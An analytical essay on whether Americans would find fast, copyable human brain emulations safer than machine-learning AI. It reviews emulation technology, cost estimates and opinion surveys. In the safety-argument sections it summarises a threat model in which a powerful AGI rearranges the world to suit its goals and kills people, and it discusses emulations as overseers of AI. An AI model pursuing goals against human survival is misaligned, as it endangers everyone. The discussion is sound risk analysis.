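# Would the public see fast, copyable human brain emulations as safer than machine-learning AI?

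## What a brain emulation is and why some researchers think it would be safer than AI

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan and run it. The model should then think and act as that person would. Most surveys and stories call this process uploading. In a press release, Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014), Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the field's 2008 roadmap with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, described it as "copying the functional structure of biological nervous systems into software". Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. After a fruit fly demonstration in 2026, Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes the field, published a post titled *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

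Some AI safety writers see emulation as a way to avoid the dangers of powerful AI, or at least as a source of help in dealing with them, because they think an emulated person would start out with human values. Others in the field think the idea is impractical or harmful to pursue.

Machine-learning AI gets its abilities from training, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers until its outputs fit a large body of data. The result isn't modelled on any particular brain, whereas an emulation would get its abilities from one brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one, because a diary holds far less information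 than its writer's brain. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. They call the diary model a simulation because it matches only the outputs, and use "emulation" for a model that also reproduces the internal causes.

Because an emulation is software, operators can copy it and run it faster than a biological brain, and both abilities matter for safety. They can start several instances from the same scan or saved state, and each instance is a copy. An emulation's speedup is the number of subjective hours it experiences in one clock hour, so an emulation with a speedup of five would complete a 40-hour working week in eight hours.

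### Scanning a brain and making the scan run

Scanning records which neurons connect to each other, through what synapses (the junctions between them), and how strongly. Every method that now has the necessary resolution works on dead tissue and destroys it. Technicians usually fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces the neurons through them, and people correct its mistakes. Electron microscopes show shape but very little chemistry. Expansion microscopy, another method, swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can show synapses, and uses fluorescent labels to mark particular proteins. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, complete wiring diagrams exist only for small animals such as a nematode worm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped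 at this resolution measures about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

To turn a wiring diagram into a working emulation, researchers need functional modelling, which supplies the rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs and changes afterwards. The simplest models treat a neuron as a leaky store of charge that fires when it reaches a threshold, and more detailed ones divide it into compartments and track the ion channels in each. Signalling over milliseconds is well understood, but learning is much harder to model because synapses strengthen over hours and grow or disappear over weeks through molecular machinery that nobody has fully worked out for even one type of neuron. Small errors in the learning rules could matter a great deal. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*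 (djbinder, 2026), a memo posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety writers publish, compares an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules to someone affected by long-term drug use, who is recognisably the same person but has altered moods, learning and personality.

Copying and training also overlap more than the definitions suggest. Nobody expects to record from every neuron in a living human brain, so modellers will have to infer much of what the scan leaves out. Zanichelli and colleagues describe modellers who already fit neuron models to data by gradient descent, the same family of methods used to train machine-learning AI. The more of an emulation that comes from such fitting, the weaker the claim that it copies a person. An emulation built partly this way might match the original person for half a minute, then drift in unplanned ways over months.

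### The argument for safety

The case for preferring emulations to machine-learning AI needs four premises:

1. An emulation is a human mind, with the values of the person whose brain it copies.
2. Human minds are more trustworthy than trained systems.
3. Copying and speedup do not undo that trust.
4. The particular people whom somebody chooses to emulate can be trusted.

Someone who rejects any one of these has reason to reject the conclusion. Researchers who favour emulation have mostly argued for the first two.

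Anna Salamon's talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, was based on joint work with Carl Shulman. Salamon argued that a sufficiently intelligent AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities) will rearrange the world to suit its goals, and that most large rearrangements would kill us. The range of possible goals is enormous, so it is very hard to build a powerful AI that would leave people alive. Emulations, by contrast, are "a relatively known quantity" because they have our values and care about keeping us intact, though Salamon qualified this with "maybe" while showing a slide of marching soldiers.

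Salamon counted speed and copying as advantages. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building an atomic bomb. If the leader in an AI race had a similar lead and could run emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, those researchers would have four thousand subjective years to design safety measures. Operators could also test an emulated person repeatedly from the same saved state and assign copies to narrow roles in which their behaviour was predictable. Salamon compared this to the Panopticon, the prison design in which inmates are always open to view, and granted that moral objections might rule it out. The talk does not address the tension between trusting emulations because they are people and gaining much of the extra safety by treating them as software that an operator can reset.

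A more recent version, without the prison, appears in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue between Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the researcher known as davidad. The organiser presents uploading as a way to run safety researchers faster if making them more productive takes too long. The hope is that an upload might come with a better guarantee of alignment (having the goals its makers intended) than a language model does. Emulated people could also check the work of AI systems at closer to the systems' own speed.

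If biological researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it sooner. Salamon therefore saw emulation as a stage on the way to AGI, and thought it probably improved the odds of a good outcome.

Another argument for the same conclusion assumes that uploads would set off runaway growth in intelligence. Nobody understands brains well enough to redesign one, so the practical way to make an upload smarter would be to try many small variations on copies and keep the smartest. This would disturb values along with intelligence, but the process starts from human values and would corrupt them only in part. On this view, an AI built from scratch would lead either to a very good outcome or to extinction, while a modified upload would be more likely to lead to something in between. It would also be slightly more likely to lead to something worse than extinction, because human brains already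 have a capacity for malice. Its makers could limit the damage by going slowly, so that each improved generation had time to find safer ways of changing the next. They could also stop at minds a little above the human level and have those minds work on AI safety.

On balance that favours uploads first, though the comparison depends heavily on the claim that AI built from scratch has no middle outcomes. Anyone who thinks a trained system could also turn out partly aligned will see a much smaller difference in safety. Going slowly works only if everyone with the technology agrees to it, which is why this line of argument leads to a recommendation for heavy regulation or a single owner.

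### Conditions under which emulation would be dangerous

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) examined what would make brain emulation catastrophic and which policies might make it safer. They found that the risk depends largely on the order in which the research happens. Emulation is safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They were less confident that it would also be safer if scanning advances faster than neuroscience. The first generation would then include more emulations, presumably because many scans would be waiting when the models worked.

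Computer security matters as much in Eckersley and Sandberg's analysis. An emulation needs processor time to run. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect that time from theft, but if attackers can steal it easily, they can fill a data centre with copies of themselves or their allies, and the technology destabilises relations between states. Publishing the methods also makes emulation safer if the computers that run it can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if they cannot. Eckersley and Sandberg leaned tentatively towards the view that the computers can be secured, and so towards open science and free software.

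That is close to the opposite of a single owner. The two sides disagree because they fear different things. Those who worry that an upload will be modified carelessly want few people to control the technology, while those who worry about one group getting far ahead find openness more appealing. Neither position depends much on the emulated person's character. Both concern the third premise, and both sides accept that a decent person's emulation could still be part of a disaster if copies spread to the wrong machines or changed too quickly.

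### Whether the research would speed up AI

Work towards emulation could make AI more dangerous before anyone had emulated a person. Researchers will first achieve partial successes, such as an accurate model of one neuron, a patch of cortex or a rule by which synapses learn. AI developers could use any of these, and none of them includes a person's values. Extracting some of the brain's abilities is easier than capturing someone's whole character, so a research programme that stalled partway would have done harm and brought no benefit. Most programmes would stall partway because the full task is so hard. Salamon also recognised that hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience all contribute to brain-like AI as well as emulation, and was less certain that anyone could make emulation come first than about any other part of the plan.

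One reply is that copying a brain does not require understanding it. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene concluded that emulation research may not help AI research very much, because it need not uncover the brain's algorithms. This argument is more convincing for scanning than for functional modelling, which means working out the rules by which neurons compute. Someone who accepted both points would fund better microscopes but hold back on better neuron models.

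djbinder doubts that the effect is large in either case. Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI progress, with a mean estimate of about 3 per cent and a most likely value of zero, and a $100 million investment in emulation would bring advanced AI forward by roughly a day. The exception would be a world in which machine learning hit a wall and the missing idea lay in the brain. A 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery worth five years of progress would raise neuroscience's expected contribution to 10 per cent, a figure djbinder calls generous. These are guesses, but they do weaken the spillover objection. What remains against emulation is mainly that it would come too late and cost too much.

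### Cost and speed as of 2026

The most specific published estimates are djbinder's. They are partly derived from the hardware chapter of the 2025 report and can be compared with it. The unit is the H100, an Nvidia chip that data centres use for AI.

| One human emulation | djbinder | Zanichelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents | A cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 H100s |
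| Running cost | $20,000 to $80,000 an hour | No estimate |
| Speedup | About 5 at most | No estimate |
| Long-term learning | Included | Left out, so the emulation forms no new memories |

djbinder's hardware figure is lower although it includes learning, and the reason is a more economical way of running the model. A straightforward simulation updates all 170 trillion synapses ten thousand times a second. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so nearly all of that work computes no change. Updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it cuts the total computation by a factor of 10 to 50, in djbinder's estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect large savings from this method, though they caution that the software for it is immature. Memory then becomes the limit, because the state of every synapse has to sit in fast memory whether or not anything is happening there.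 Three and a half petabytes, at 80 gigabytes a chip, comes to about 44,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the rounded figure of 40,000 gives the upper price of $80,000.

The lower half of the range rests on the more doubtful assumption that engineers can delete the weakest synapses, up to 90 per cent of them in the most optimistic case. Nobody has tested this in a realistic brain model. If those synapses hold part of what makes the person that person, deleting them would undermine the first premise. The upper end could also be too low, because djbinder allows that the variables involved in learning may need higher numerical precision. That would raise the memory needed to about 4.5 petabytes, or about 56,000 chips. djbinder discloses that the AI model Claude mostly wrote the appendices containing the detailed calculations, but the main sums do check out.

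The need to synchronize thousands of chips limits the emulation's speed. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond (100 microseconds), and every chip must finish one step before any can begin the next. With 20,000 chips, the neuron calculations alone take about 11 microseconds per step. Running at five times real time allows 20 microseconds per step, which leaves some time for communication between chips, but running at ten times real time allows only 10, which is too short even for the calculations. Existing simulations are far slower. In 2024 a team simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at about 1/120 of real time, so one second of brain activity took two minutes. At a speedup of five, Salamon's four-year lead would give twenty years of thinking time instead of four thousand.

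These numbers all assume that a moderately detailed neuron model is enough. The 2008 roadmap put the computing power for a human brain at 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations a second, depending on the level of detail, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call the requirement radically uncertain. The estimates also use mid-2020s chips and prices, though nobody expects human emulations that soon. Maximilian Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, wrote in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that the first might arrive by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, but could take 20 to 50 years longer. Hardware will have changed a good deal by then, so the figures are better evidence that early emulations would be scarce and slow than that later ones would be.

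### Why the 2026 memo calls the safety case weak

The first difficulty is timing, because djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, well before anyone could emulate a person. Even with superintelligent help, growing neurons for experiments, testing the method on mice and scanning a human brain would take at least six months and more likely over a year. Emulations would therefore arrive after the period in which safety writers most want them.

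They would also be poor value. If running an emulation costs $40,000 an hour and it thinks one to five times as fast as a person, an hour of an emulated expert's thought costs $8,000 to $40,000, against about $200 for the living expert. The same chips could run more than a thousand instances of a leading AI model. An emulation therefore has to offer something that only a human can, and djbinder considers several possibilities. Studying an emulation to learn what humans value seems unnecessary when researchers can interview living people and language models have already been trained on so much human writing. Making an emulation smarter looks risky, since small chemical changes already alter personality and a large gain in intelligence would take a much bigger change.

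djbinder also attacks the second premise directly. Researchers can see more of what goes on inside language models than inside people, and will have spent much more effort designing and testing them. It is not obvious that humans are trustworthy, and less obvious that they would remain so in circumstances as strange as an emulation's. A faulty emulation might be "effectively drunk or insane". The remark about visibility needs some qualification, because an emulation is software too and its operators could read every variable in it. Any advantage for language models has to lie in how well researchers understand what they read. The point about strange circumstances is harder to answer. Ordinary trust in people comes from experience of people with bodies, neighbours and one life each, and no such record exists for copies.

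According to the memo, emulations might be ready in time to help only if governments halted AI development for long enough. djbinder gives a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful at all and, if they would be, a 10 per cent chance that politics would permit such a halt. After accounting for how little early funding would speed up the work, he estimates that spending $100 million would reduce existential risk at a rate of 0.3 basis points per billion dollars (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). These inputs are admittedly invented, but anyone who argues for a much higher estimate would need to explain which input is wrong.

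djbinder lists as a possible advantage of emulations that people might trust them for social or political reasons, whatever their technical merits, but briefly dismisses it on the grounds that emulations would add little legitimacy when living humans with AI tools could do the overseeing. The memo offers no evidence about what people think, and the other writers discussed here hardly raise the matter. Public opinion may not match how safe emulations actually are. Their safety depends on scanning, learning rules, computer security and the character of the first person emulated, while public trust depends on what people think an emulation is and whom they expect it to harm. Most people might regard a faithful emulation as a program with a dead person's voice. They might also warm to an emulation that talks like an old friend even though its learning rules are wrong and its character is slowly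 changing.

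## What surveys about uploading measure and what they leave unasked

No pollster appears to have asked people whether they would feel safer with emulations or with machine-learning AI. The closest result comes from a 2023 survey of US adults, in which 59 per cent opposed uploading human minds to computers. This is some evidence that the public would not welcome emulation as the safer technology, but it is hard to say how strong, because people can oppose uploading for reasons that have little to do with danger.

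### Approving of it, wanting it, banning it and fearing it

Researchers can ask whether uploading is morally acceptable, whether respondents would want it for themselves, whether a government should ban it, or whether it would endanger other people. Answers to the first three questions are only a rough guide to whether people expect harm. Someone might think it wrong to give up a living body for a computer and still expect the resulting emulation to harm nobody, while someone who admires the first volunteer's courage may dread a data centre full of that volunteer's copies. The first three answers can also differ from one another. A person who doesn't want to upload may not mind if others do. Laakasuo, Sundvall, Francis and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, illustrate this with glasses, since most people don't need them but it would be strange to condemn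 those who wear them. Moral disapproval doesn't always bring support for a ban either. Many people disapprove of adultery without wanting to make it a crime.

Even a question about harm would not be enough if it covered emulation alone. Salamon and others who favour emulation do not say that it is safe. They say that it is less dangerous than building powerful AI from scratch, which is a comparison, whereas "uploading is bad" is an absolute judgement. The same person can believe both. Suppose three people rate the danger of each technology from 0 to 10 and oppose anything they rate above 4:

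| | Danger of emulation | Danger of machine-learning AI | Opposes uploading? | Thinks which is safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 9 | Yes | Emulation |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | Yes | AI |
| Carla | 3 | 2 | No | AI |

Ann and Ben would give a pollster the same answer about uploading, but Ann accepts the safety writers' comparison and Ben rejects it. Carla doesn't object to uploading but thinks AI is safer.

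Ann's opposition still matters politically. Although she fears AI more than emulations, she would vote against an emulation programme unless she thought AI was the likely alternative. Many people would prefer that nobody build either.

### What the AIMS survey asked

The 59 per cent comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that tracks American attitudes to AI, began in 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) describes the design. The researchers repeat the survey and publish their plans before collecting data. They surveyed 3,500 people across one round in 2021 and two in 2023. The uploading questions were in one of the 2023 rounds, a supplement about AI safety with 1,099 respondents. The researchers weighted the answers by raking, which adjusts how much each person counts, one characteristic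 at a time, until the sample matches the census on those characteristics.

Two questions in the supplement concerned uploading, but neither mentioned copying, speedup, danger to other people, or the alternative of building AI. One respondent could therefore have answered with a dying parent in mind and another with a billionaire buying immortality.

The supplement also covered bans on several technologies. The Sentience Institute reports these results:

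| Position | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose uploading human minds to computers | 59% |
| Support a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AIs | 70% |
| Support a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans | 71% |
| Support a global ban on developing robot-human hybrids | 72% |
| Support a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | 63% |

Respondents were at least as willing to ban machine-enhanced humans and human-machine hybrids as they were to ban sentient machines, meaning machines capable of experiences such as pain and pleasure. They were more willing to ban these combinations than to ban machines smarter than any human. These results give reason to doubt that a human component would reassure people.

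However, the institute didn't define "enhanced human" or "hybrid", and it grants that nobody knows what respondents had in mind. It presumes that they were thinking of something futuristic rather than hearing aids or artificial limbs. It also suggests that an uploaded mind might count as a hybrid or an enhanced human, but respondents may not share that classification. If they pictured a soldier with a computer in his skull, for example, we can learn very little from their answers about how they view emulations.

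The institute offers several explanations for the support for these bans, with different implications for how emulations compare with AI. People may fear all advanced AI and anything connected with it, in which case an emulation would gain little from its human origin. They may feel that the technology threatens what is distinctive about being human, which could make an emulation more objectionable than a chatbot, since nobody mistakes a chatbot for an altered human being. They may also prefer things as they are, or be prejudiced against minds because of what they are made of, and either would count against both technologies. The published percentages cannot show which of these explanations are right.

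### Why 59 per cent and 63 per cent do not make a ranking

The figures for opposition to uploading (59 per cent) and support for banning smarter-than-human AI (63 per cent) differ in too many ways to show that Americans find AI slightly more dangerous.

The questions use different verbs. Opposing something is a weaker position than wanting the law to forbid it, so fewer than 59 per cent might have supported a ban on uploading. But people also tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. In the supplement, 71 per cent supported government regulation that slows AI development when asked about supporting it, and 37 per cent opposed it when asked about opposing it. Those figures add up to 108 per cent, so some people must be ready to agree with either version. Nobody can tell how much, or in which direction, changing "oppose" to "support a ban" would have moved the uploading figure.

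The two questions also describe technologies with different levels of intelligence. The AI question is about something smarter than humans, while the uploading question doesn't specify ability, and an ordinary person's emulation would start with that person's intelligence. A fair comparison would make the emulation and the AI both human-level or both superhuman.

The reported percentages also hide how strongly people agree. For agree-or-disagree statements in AIMS, the researchers combine "somewhat agree", "agree" and "strongly agree", so mild and strong agreement can produce the same percentage. They also leave out everyone who chose "no opinion". Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) describe this method for the survey's main rounds in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. The institute does not say in its summary of the supplement whether the 59 per cent was calculated the same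 way.

Another result from the supplement shows how much such a rule can matter. When asked about the pace of AI development, 49 per cent of respondents said it was too fast, 30 per cent said it was fine, 2.5 per cent said it was too slow and 19 per cent were uncertain. Excluding the uncertain respondents raises "too fast" from 49 to 60 per cent. A much smaller adjustment could remove the gap between uploading and AI. Suppose that the 59 per cent for uploading counts everyone, while the 63 per cent for AI counts only people with an opinion. If 7 per cent had no opinion about uploading, excluding them would raise the uploading figure to 63 per cent. Anyone can recalculate both figures on the same basis from the raw answers, which Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues published in the dataset *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*.

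Even after recalculation, a four-point difference between different questions would mean very little, because the institute's two samples from 2023 differed by eight points on nearly the same question. Support for banning sentient AI was 62 per cent in the main round and 70 per cent in the supplement.

The percentages could not rank the technologies even if the wording and the arithmetic matched, because they do not show which people gave which answers. If both figures are shares of the whole sample, the 59 per cent who oppose uploading and the 63 per cent who want the AI ban must overlap by at least 22 per cent of the sample and could overlap by as much as 59 per cent. With the smallest overlap, 37 per cent oppose uploading without wanting the AI ban, and 41 per cent want the AI ban without opposing uploading. With the largest, nobody opposes uploading alone and 4 per cent want only the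 AI ban. The raw data could show the actual overlap but not how Ann and Ben differ, because a person who objects to both technologies may consider either one worse.

### Beliefs about souls and about mattering

Laakasuo and colleagues looked for the beliefs behind moral judgements of uploading. They analysed answers from 1,007 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays its users to take part in studies. Everyone read a short story in which a scientist injects himself with microscopic robots that replace his nerve cells one at a time and copy the brain's functions to a computer. The robots then shut down, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer.

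Participants rated nine statements about the scientist's decision, such as whether it was morally correct or appalling, from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged these ratings, with higher scores meaning more approval. They also asked participants what happens to the conscious personality after death. The 298 people who thought it ends averaged 4.58, the 369 who were unsure averaged 4.21, and the 340 who believed in some kind of survival averaged 3.91.

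Participants who felt more strongly that they mattered, meaning that their existence was significant and valuable in the wider scheme of things, also approved of uploading less. The feelings that life makes sense and that it has a direction were each linked to slightly lower approval when the researchers tested them separately, but not once they took mattering into account. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people who expect to leave a legacy have less use for a technological afterlife. They also suggest that these people may see uploading as a violation of the natural order of body and mind.

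These findings are good evidence that people judge uploading partly on grounds other than safety. Whether a soul survives death may matter a good deal to whether someone should abandon his body for a computer, but it has no obvious bearing on whether an emulation would attack a power grid. Earlier studies with the same kind of story also linked condemnation to disgust and concerns about purity. Such objections would not apply to machine-learning AI in the same way, because no one's soul or body is at stake when a company trains a language model. Someone could condemn uploading on religious grounds and still expect an uploaded person to be less dangerous than an AI.

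The effects are small, however. Mattering and approval correlated at −0.19, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in approval between people. Laakasuo and colleagues report that mattering made the most difference to people who were unsure about an afterlife, but the margins of error for the three groups overlap so widely that I put little weight on that result.

The analysis was also exploratory, as the researchers had not committed to it in advance. They did not measure how dangerous participants thought the emulation would be, so fear could explain some of the remaining variation.

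Participants may have been reacting partly to suicide, since the man in the story acts alone and his body ends up dead. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that an earlier study controlled for attitudes to suicide and its other results still held. They chose a story in which the body dies so that nobody would imagine two copies of the same mind. That made sense for a study of souls, but it left out copying, which is one of the features that matter most for safety.

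Participants were also less hostile to uploading than the AIMS figure suggests. Weighting the three averages by group size gives 4.2, slightly above the midpoint of the scale, and even believers in an afterlife scored only just below the midpoint. Religion alone therefore cannot explain why these participants mildly approved of uploading while a national majority opposed it. The story probably raised approval, because in it the upload works perfectly and the only person at risk is the adult who chose it. A general question about uploading human minds includes neither of these assurances.

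Survey results also depend on how participants are recruited. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues ran the AIMS survey on a nationally representative sample of 1,099 Americans, recruited through the polling firm Ipsos and other panels, and on 1,510 recruited through Prolific. The two samples differed significantly on 82 per cent of the questions. Thirty-six per cent of the Prolific sample had no religion or were agnostic or atheist, compared with 22 per cent of the representative sample. Prolific users also saw less risk in AI, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. About 65 per cent of the participants in Laakasuo and colleagues' study were atheists or agnostics, so its average score is a poor estimate of public opinion. The link between afterlife beliefs and disapproval may hold more widely, but that needs testing on a representative sample.

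### Fear of AI in 2026

Emulation could win a comparison with AI without being popular, because AI has become unpopular. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought the pace was too fast, as did 54 per cent of Republicans.

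A Quinnipiac poll from the same month covers a risk closer to the ones AI safety writers fear. Our World in Data reported in November 2026 that 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 52 per cent were concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race. The wording differs too much to treat the 21-point difference as a rise in concern, since a threat to survival is a broader idea than extinction.

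The growth in concern about AI's pace is also smaller than it looks. Among people who gave a view on the pace, the share saying "too fast" rose from 60 per cent in the AIMS supplement to about 66 per cent in AP-NORC's poll three years later. The increase among all respondents is larger, from 49 to 64 per cent, because nearly a fifth of the AIMS respondents were uncertain, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave one of its three main answers.

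Other polling also suggests that much of the change had happened by 2023. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was again 52 per cent in June 2026. In the AIMS series on sentient AI, support for a ban rose more steadily, from 58 per cent in 2021 to 62 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in 2024. The 2023 figure for uploading may not be badly out of date if attitudes to uploading follow general concern about AI, but opposition has probably grown if they follow attitudes to sentient machines.

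People's answers also depend on whom they imagine AI affecting. In a February 2026 survey about the next 20 years, 40 per cent of respondents expected AI's effect on society to be negative, but only 31 per cent expected a negative effect on themselves (Pew Research Center, *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative*, 2026). This is an even bigger problem for questions about uploading, because those at risk could be the person who uploads, the family left behind or everyone else.

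None of these polls mentions emulation, so they measure how worried people are about AI, but not whether an emulated person would worry them less. Labow reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Safety writers hope that emulated researchers could help with that. Voters might accept an emulated engineer as a supervisor for AI systems if they think of the engineer as human, but those who see the engineer as another AI would want a living person in charge of both.

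## Whether people would class an emulation as a human or as an AI

The first premise of the safety argument is that an emulation is a human mind. Public trust depends less on whether this is true than on whether people would believe it, and the evidence suggests that most Americans would only partly believe it. When researchers describe a machine as an exact copy of a human brain, people become more willing to attribute feelings to it, but on average they still rate it far below a chimpanzee. No study seems to have asked people directly whether an emulation is a human or an AI, so the evidence comes from ratings of consciousness, moral concern and rights.

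### A survey that counted emulations as AI from the start

In the AIMS survey, described in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) told respondents that "robots/AIs" include "virtual copies of human brains". Anyone who took that literally and agreed that robots/AIs might harm future generations was including emulations in that judgment. Many respondents probably pictured a robot or a chatbot and forgot the rest of the definition, but there is no way to tell how many. The survey's general questions about AI therefore can't be used to compare views of machine-learning AI with the answers to its questions about uploading.

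One group of questions did separate emulations from other AI, asking respondents to rate their moral concern for several kinds of AI on a scale from 1 to 5. Exact digital copies of human brains had the highest average, 3.43, just above the 3.34 for human-like companion robots. If people thought of a copied brain as a human being in digital form, the gap should have been much larger than 0.09. More likely, both scored high because they resemble humans.

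People also extend moral concern to things they believe are mindless. In the PRISM podcast episode *A Future with Digital Minds?*, the Cambridge social scientist Lucius Caviola described an experiment with a version of ChatGPT that claimed to suffer. In each of three rounds, participants could earn an extra five cents by pressing a button to harm it. Most of them rated its capacity for suffering at or near zero, yet on average they pressed the button only 1.4 times. Some explained that they didn't want to be the sort of person who would harm it. A fairly high score for moral concern is therefore weak evidence that people think something has a mind.

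### Emma, a colleague who turns out to be an AI

Questions about consciousness are more relevant. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, Ladak and Caviola report one main experiment and four supplementary ones, all preregistered, with 3,455 participants in total. In the main experiment, as Caviola describes it, more than 1,000 Americans imagined working for a company in the year 2100 and meeting a new colleague called Emma on an hour-long video call. Emma was warm, a little shy at first, and talked about her life and dreams. Participants learned only afterwards that she was an AI designed to be indistinguishable from a human.

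Participants then rated how far Emma has real feelings, from 0 to 100, and rated some familiar comparisons on the same scale. The human scored close to 100, the chimpanzee a little less, the ant about 45 and ChatGPT about 10. Each participant read one of six versions of the story, most of which added something to the previous version. The scores below are the approximate ones Caviola gave in the interview.

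| What the version added | Emma's average rating |
|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour on one video call | Just above ChatGPT |
| All experts agree that she is conscious | Between ChatGPT and the ant |
| A year of daily contact and a strong emotional bond | Slightly higher, still below the ant |
| She is an exact digital copy of a human brain, down to each neuron and synapse | Very slightly below the ant |
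| A robot body that looks and moves like a human one | Level with the ant |
| She is a childhood friend whose brain surgeons replaced with chips, neuron by neuron | Above the ant, but nearer to it than to the chimpanzee |

The fourth version is the closest to an emulation, but its rating is in one way too favorable to emulations. By that point participants had to assume that they had been friends with Emma for a year and that every expert agreed about her consciousness. A newly started emulation would have neither advantage.

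The way the story introduces Emma may have lowered her ratings. Participants first learn that she is an AI they had mistaken for a person, and only after that unpleasant surprise do they learn about the copied brain. Caviola does not mention whose brain it was. Participants might have rated the same software higher if the story had begun with a particular woman, her illness and her decision to have her brain scanned.

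The averages also hide wide disagreement. Ladak and Caviola found that many participants rated the more advanced systems very low and many others rated them very high. If half the public rated Emma at 5 and the other half at 80, her average would be about 43, close to the ant's, although hardly anyone would think of her as like an ant. A public divided in that way would behave differently from a uniformly doubtful one, because some people would treat switching off an emulation as killing, while others would see it as just closing a program.

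Experts are much more willing than the public to accept that an emulation could be conscious. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Brad Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 90 per cent chance that computers could in principle have subjective experience. According to Caviola, only about 23 per cent of the public think this is possible. The experts' reasons included whole brain emulation and the gradual replacement argument, which holds that engineers could turn a conscious brain into a digital one piece by piece, with no obvious point at which consciousness would stop. They also thought simulated brains were more likely than machine-learning systems to be conscious in principle.

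People who study digital minds for a living may have chosen the subject because they already believed in such minds. Caviola replies that AI researchers recruited through their conference papers gave very similar answers in a separate survey. The public and the specialists at least agree that a copied brain is more plausible as a mind than a trained system. But people who write about emulation as a route to safe AI mostly share the specialists' assumptions, and they may overestimate how much the word "brain" will sway a general audience.

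### Clever but unfeeling

Psychologists who study mind perception usually distinguish agency, which covers planning and self-control, from experience, which covers sensations and emotions (reviewed in Jang, Lee and Song, 2026, *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*). People see adult humans as high in both, but they typically grant machines some agency and almost no experience. Researchers could therefore test indirectly whether people class an emulation as a human or a machine by asking how much agency and experience they think it has.

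In one online study, 400 Americans read about future "digital humans", computer simulations that reproduce human bodies and brains in exact detail. The description said that digital humans would be able to suffer and feel pleasure exactly as biological humans do. Participants still rated digital humans' capacity for suffering at 54 out of 100, where 100 meant the same as a typical human, and rated chimpanzees' at 87. They rated digital humans as more intelligent than chimpanzees, at 77 versus 57. This combination of higher intelligence and lower capacity for suffering is close to how people would describe a machine.

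Participants also thought it much less bad to harm a digital human (44) than a chimpanzee (84). Doubts about suffering seem to explain much of this gap, because participants' suffering ratings predicted their harm ratings far better than their intelligence ratings did. Half of the participants then had a four-round conversation with GPT-4o, an AI model instructed to persuade them that harming a digital human would be as wrong as harming a biological one. Their average suffering rating for digital humans rose from 54 to 64, and their average harm rating rose from 44 to 57, still well below the rating for chimpanzees. The researchers suspected that some people had given the answer they thought was wanted.

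Sytsma and Snater got a more favorable result in a different experiment, reported in the supplemental materials for *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*. They asked 886 people to imagine that scientists had scanned and duplicated them. Some were told the duplicate was an android with a perfect computer simulation of their brain inside a body that looked just like theirs, and the rest were told it was a physical copy built molecule by molecule. Participants rated 25 statements about the duplicate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly).

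| The duplicate would ... | Android with simulated brain | Physical copy |
|---|---|---|
| be conscious | 4.70 | 4.79 |
| be capable of morality | 4.58 | 4.69 |
| be responsible for its actions | 4.88 | 4.95 |
| feel pain when injured | 4.25 | 4.88 |
| be alive | 4.47 | 4.96 |
| deserve human rights | 4.46 | 5.07 |

Only the differences in pain, life and human rights were statistically significant after correction for 25 comparisons. The answers about morality and responsibility are the most relevant to safety, and on those the android scored about the same as the flesh-and-blood version. This is the best evidence available that people might treat an emulation as a moral agent, but the agreement was mild, since 5 on the scale means "agree a little".

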